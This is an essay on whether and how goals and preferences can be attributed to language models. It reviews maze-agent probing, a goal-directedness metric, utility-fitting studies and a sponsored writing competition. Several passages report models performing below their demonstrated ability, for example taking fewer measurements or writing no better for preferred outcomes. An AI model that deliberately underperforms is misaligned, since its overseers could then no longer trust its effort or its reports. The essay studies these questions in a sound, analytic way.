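We can predict Hamlet's next line from his wish for revenge, but not whether the actor will leave the stage when a fire alarm rings. Similarly, when a language model plays a secret service agent, we can predict what the agent will say next from the agent's wish to hide the breach. We can predict what happens when the user ends the game from the model's disposition to follow the user's instructions. We can attribute both goals without contradiction because one belongs to the character and the other to the model playing it.

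A third candidate is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with written records of observations, plans and goals. The main example in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents all ran on the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that little besides this goal would unify all these conversations. Bennett gives much the same reason for attributing the goal of getting food to an animal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on Dennett's view the agent has a desire.

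That desire can't belong to GPT-3.5 alone, since the same model also ran neighbours who weren't planning a party. If we moved the sentence about the party to a neighbour's file, we would expect that neighbour to start sending invitations. The goal therefore belongs to the model together with its file. The philosopher Christian List makes a similar distinction in *Can AI systems have free will?*, where he attributes agency to the whole system that a computer implements rather than to the physical device.

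We can't predict the invitations from the rival, goal-free description "it does what is written in its file." They aren't in the file, so we still have to ask what a person planning a party would do.

### Walking through a maze made of text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested a goal of this kind, one that the prompt supplies. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model was given a whole grid as text, with one symbol for each cell, and had to reach a goal cell one move at a time.

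The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on each side, and each had one of six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. The researchers made ten grids for each combination and ran the agent ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in all. They stopped a run once it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest route. Their main measure was the share of moves that were optimal. They also measured how variable the agent's choices were and how far those choices departed from an optimal policy.

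All three measures got worse as the grids got larger or had more walls. The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It always chose an optimal move in grids with no walls, but did so 66.6% of the time in the mazes.

The perfect score in open grids is weaker evidence for "it wants to reach the goal square" than it seems, because a simple rule is also always optimal there: "if the goal is further right, go right; if it is further up, go up", and likewise for left and down. In a maze, following that rule would lead the agent into walls. Exactly one move is best at each point, so a forecaster who gives that move a probability of 66.6% does about 0.55 bits a move better than random guessing. But someone who expected the agent to follow each corridor without turning back would also predict many moves, and only its moves at junctions would distinguish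 this habit from pursuit of the goal. The researchers compared the agent with an optimal policy instead of with such rules, so we can't tell from the scores how much predictive leverage the goal gives.

They then reflected each grid, rotated it by a quarter turn, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure. This counts against a habit such as CoinRun's "keep going right", which would fail in a reflected grid, but not against "go towards the goal symbol", because the symbol and the instruction to reach it stayed the same.

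A locked door tests whether the agent wants to reach the goal square or follows the simpler rule of heading for the symbol. In one set of 100 runs, the agent had to fetch a key before it could get through the door. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, so an agent that wants to reach the square should make the detour, while one that only heads for the symbol would walk up to the door and stay there. The agent succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

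The researchers next removed the door and left the key. The agent still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Since 97.2% of all moves were optimal, those non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total, and the goal still predicts nearly everything the agent did. Some random mistakes should also lead towards the key, because in open space about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given square. Still, the 17% is hard to explain if the agent's only goal is to reach the goal square.

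In a third layout, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, a preference that the goal of reaching the square doesn't predict. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key, but with about a hundred runs of each kind the difference could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The agent may also pick up the key in case it turns out to be useful. Making the route with the key longer would show how large a detour the agent would take to get it.

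### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues tested what the model had encoded about the grid by training probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. They trained the probes to predict, from that activity and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

The better probe was right about 70% of the time. Where it reached 75.7%, a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1%. The better probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it recovered walls poorly. But even in the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. An agent that wants to reach the goal needs roughly this information. But the prompt contains the whole map, so finding this information inside the model is weak evidence that the model wants to reach the goal.

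A better use of the map is to explain mistakes. A move that is wrong in the real grid may be right according to a faulty map, like the delivery drone's. The researchers worked out the best moves on the map they had decoded and compared them with what the agent did:

| Wall density | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
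|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes made sense on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but some wrong moves would make sense on any inaccurate map by chance, and the inaccuracy may lie in the probe rather than the model. Treating the decoded map as the agent's beliefs also usually predicted its moves less well than using the real grid did, with averages of 82.5% and 86.9% over the five grid sizes.

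The score rose above the real grid's when the researchers considered three, five or ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. But if a move counts as correct whenever it suits any one of the candidates, adding candidates can only raise the score. This is a milder version of the freedom to choose beliefs after seeing the behaviour. A stricter test would measure whether the decoded map improves a forecast that already uses the real grid.

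The model writes out some reasoning before each move. The probes' accuracy on the map fell from about 75% before this reasoning to 60% after it, while their accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before the reasoning, a probe could also predict the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to represent a rough plan before the reasoning and mainly the next step after it, though always predicting "keep going straight" would also beat random guessing.

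Finally, the researchers replaced parts of the agent's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. If the agent uses its map to choose moves, changing the map should change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the kind of place where the probes had read the map, did not change the moves. The probes therefore found information about the goal square, but these experiments don't show that the agent uses the copy they found.

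### Separating willingness from ability

An agent that gets lost in a maze may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

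In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks out of three, four or five. It could measure each block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. The researchers tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 18 and the model's real towers 17, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A model that estimates heights badly can still score 1 if its real towers are as tall on average as its simulated ones.

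All eight models took fewer measurements when they had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made the results worse.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current ones from their scores. The more lasting finding is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks. A score on one task therefore helps predict performance on another, as it should if it measures something about the model. But a low score may not indicate weak motivation. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have rewarded short answers, and a model trying to finish quickly will take fewer measurements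 too.

### Utilities fitted to thousands of choices

The prompts in the next experiments don't give the models goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

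They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to that point. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

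This utility function could have failed to fit the models' choices, unlike one that rewards whatever happened. The study used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, so the 1,000 fitted numbers are far too few to list a choice for every pair. Someone who chose at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models had them in less than 1%.

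The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices, more accurately for larger models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. At the average accuracy, recording a choice takes about 0.69 fewer bits with the utilities than with guessing.

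The fitted goals pass a demanding held-out test, but the comparison is again with random guessing, which is easy to beat. A rule that ranks outcomes by how favourably people write about them might predict many of the same choices without attributing any desire to the model. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training text explains why models' utilities become more similar as the models get larger.

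### Changing the wording and the order

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing them, relabelling the options, and placing the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders improved their predictions of held-out choices. But averaging would help just as much if the models were simply biased towards one letter and the bias affected their answers only when neither option was clearly preferred.

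Other studies of different choices found less stability. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that leading models' apparent cultural values varied greatly with the question's format. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), rewording the prompt usually changed little, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models tested. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports that changing the prompt's language could raise the payment a model would accept for an inconvenience up to a hundredfold.

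A language model can have a preference even if the order of the options affects its choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found an order effect in every model, but the estimated value of each feature changed little when the options were swapped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that choices depended on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant features.

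We can cancel a model's bias towards "A" by asking twice with the options swapped, but the effects of context are harder to average away. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the context in which it is deployed. If the ranking depends on context, we have to attribute it to the model in that context.

### Offering models what they prefer

We expect someone who wants an outcome to work for it as well as choose it in a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models then judged pairs of entries without knowing what the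 sponsor had promised.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Knowing the model's ranking would save a forecaster about 0.0004 bits per comparison, compared with 0.69 bits for the held-out choices. Entries written for a preferred outcome also did no better than entries written when no outcome was offered.

The models could write better entries than they ordinarily did. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and the need to do well, their entries beat the ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. What a sponsor would pay for also sometimes affected their entries. Those written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor.

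We could still defend the fitted goals by supposing that the models didn't believe the promises. Bellot and colleagues showed for a medical AI that even a known goal may not predict behaviour if we don't know the accompanying beliefs. But the harmful causes were as imaginary as the promises, and they did affect the writing. Anyone who proposes disbelief therefore has to explain why it applied only to the good outcomes, and test that explanation in a new experiment. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an earlier 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but didn't reliably predict how well they did a task.

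The evidence is more favourable when models have to act on their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of the same length, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models had more consistent preferences, although the researchers had to correct for several models' strong tendency to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position.

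Nearly every model also preferred what Wang and colleagues call leisure. The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then composed questions that would call for similar answers. Models usually chose these questions over ones from real people. "It wants leisure" predicts this, but so does "it picks the question whose answer it would be most likely to write anyway". The second description doesn't attribute a desire to the model, and it follows closely from how the researchers composed the questions.

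### Usefulness against inconsistency

Dennett defines agency by predictive success, while List treats that success only as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence of gravity.

For free will, he adds that an agent's mental states must make a difference to its actions. This means that an act would not happen without the state but would still happen in similar circumstances if the state were present. By this standard, the fitted rankings may well control which of two outcomes a model picks. But in the writing competition, changing the prize from an outcome near the bottom of the ranking to one near the top made no detectable difference.

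Critics object that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. In reply, List argues that a model may still form stable beliefs because they help it predict text, and cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found internal representations of places and dates that persisted when they varied the prompt.

When a model's answers vary with the prompt, attributing beliefs and goals to it still helps us predict its answers if a short rule covers the variation. One such rule is that the model believes what a plausible prompt tells it about its own identity, which covers Gemini's answers both as itself and as Qwen. If we instead need a separate set of beliefs and goals for every prompt, the description grows like the stock trader's list of whims and is soon no shorter than a list of the answers.

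The essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, written when GPT-4 was the most capable model, argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available, because developers train these systems instead of programming each step and the physical and design stances are of little help to someone writing a prompt. A reader replied that "want" carries different expectations for a thermostat and a person. Nobody who says a thermostat wants the room warm expects it to make long-term plans. On this view, the word is of little use for language models until we learn which expectations hold for them. For example, someone who knew only that a model prefers one outcome to another would probably have expected it to write a better essay for the outcome it prefers.
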